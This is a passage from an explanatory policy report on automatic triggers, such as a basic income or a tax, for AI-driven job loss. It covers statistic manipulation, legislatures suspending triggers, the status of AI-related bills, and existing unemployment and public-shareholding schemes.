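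A government that must pay when a statistic passes a threshold has a reason to influence the statistic. In 2005 Argentina issued securities that paid investors extra when its economy grew fast enough. It later changed how it calculated growth and cut its 2013 figure from the 4.9% it had first announced to 3.0%, just below the 3.22% that would have triggered a payment. In 2023 a London court awarded the investors about €1.3 billion. Unemployed clerks would have no such contract to enforce in court. In the United States, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report.

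Companies can also manipulate figures. Casar expects them to distort token counts, so he would also measure the computing power they use. A law could protect the indicator that triggers it by fixing the formula in advance and requiring agreement between two sources, such as the official survey and private payroll records.

A legislature can also suspend the trigger. From 1997, a formula was supposed to cut what Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, paid doctors whenever spending grew too fast. Congress overrode the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014, then abolished the formula. Yet Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and Congress has hardly interfered, apart from delaying one increase by six months in 1983. Politicians seem far more willing to suspend automatic losses than automatic payments, which suggests that a triggered basic income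 would be more likely to survive than a triggered tax.

Casar's bill combines the two, but PolicyRisk notes that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies. A Singularity would probably qualify as one, so officials could cut off the funding in the situation Congress had created it for.

In the worked example, a prepared policy costs 0.8 on average if politicians are certain not to suspend the trigger. If there is more than about a 15% chance that they will suspend it and leave people with no help, acting at once costs less on average, provided that an early law would survive. As with any early law, opponents of a trigger must win a vote to remove it, but this offers little protection against a government determined to repeal it.

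### What governments have enacted

None of the AI-specific schemes described here had become law by December 2026. Congress's record of Casar's bill shows only that it went to two House committees, one on education and workforce and one on taxation. Casar's office lists the AFT, a large teachers' union, among the bill's supporters. The plans from Schatz, Wyden, Kelly and Sanders were still proposals, as were Anthropic's framework and Litan's insurance scheme.

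Governments designed their existing triggers for ordinary unemployment. America's Extended Benefits is one example. Another is Canada's unemployment insurance, which adjusts every month to the jobless rate in each region. Where unemployment is higher, people need fewer hours of past work to qualify (as few as 420, down from 700) and can claim for longer (up to 45 weeks). When a firm cuts workers' hours, Germany replaces 60% of their lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents, but only if the lack of work is temporary.

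Governments have gone further with public shareholding, though mostly for reasons unrelated to a Singularity. A 2025 American law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, that would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18, but the law gives nothing to adults who might lose their jobs before then. Norway's oil fund holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and its largest investments include the chipmaker Nvidia. Norway built the fund to save its oil money for later generations, but the fund is also a larger hedge against a Singularity than any country has created for that purpose.
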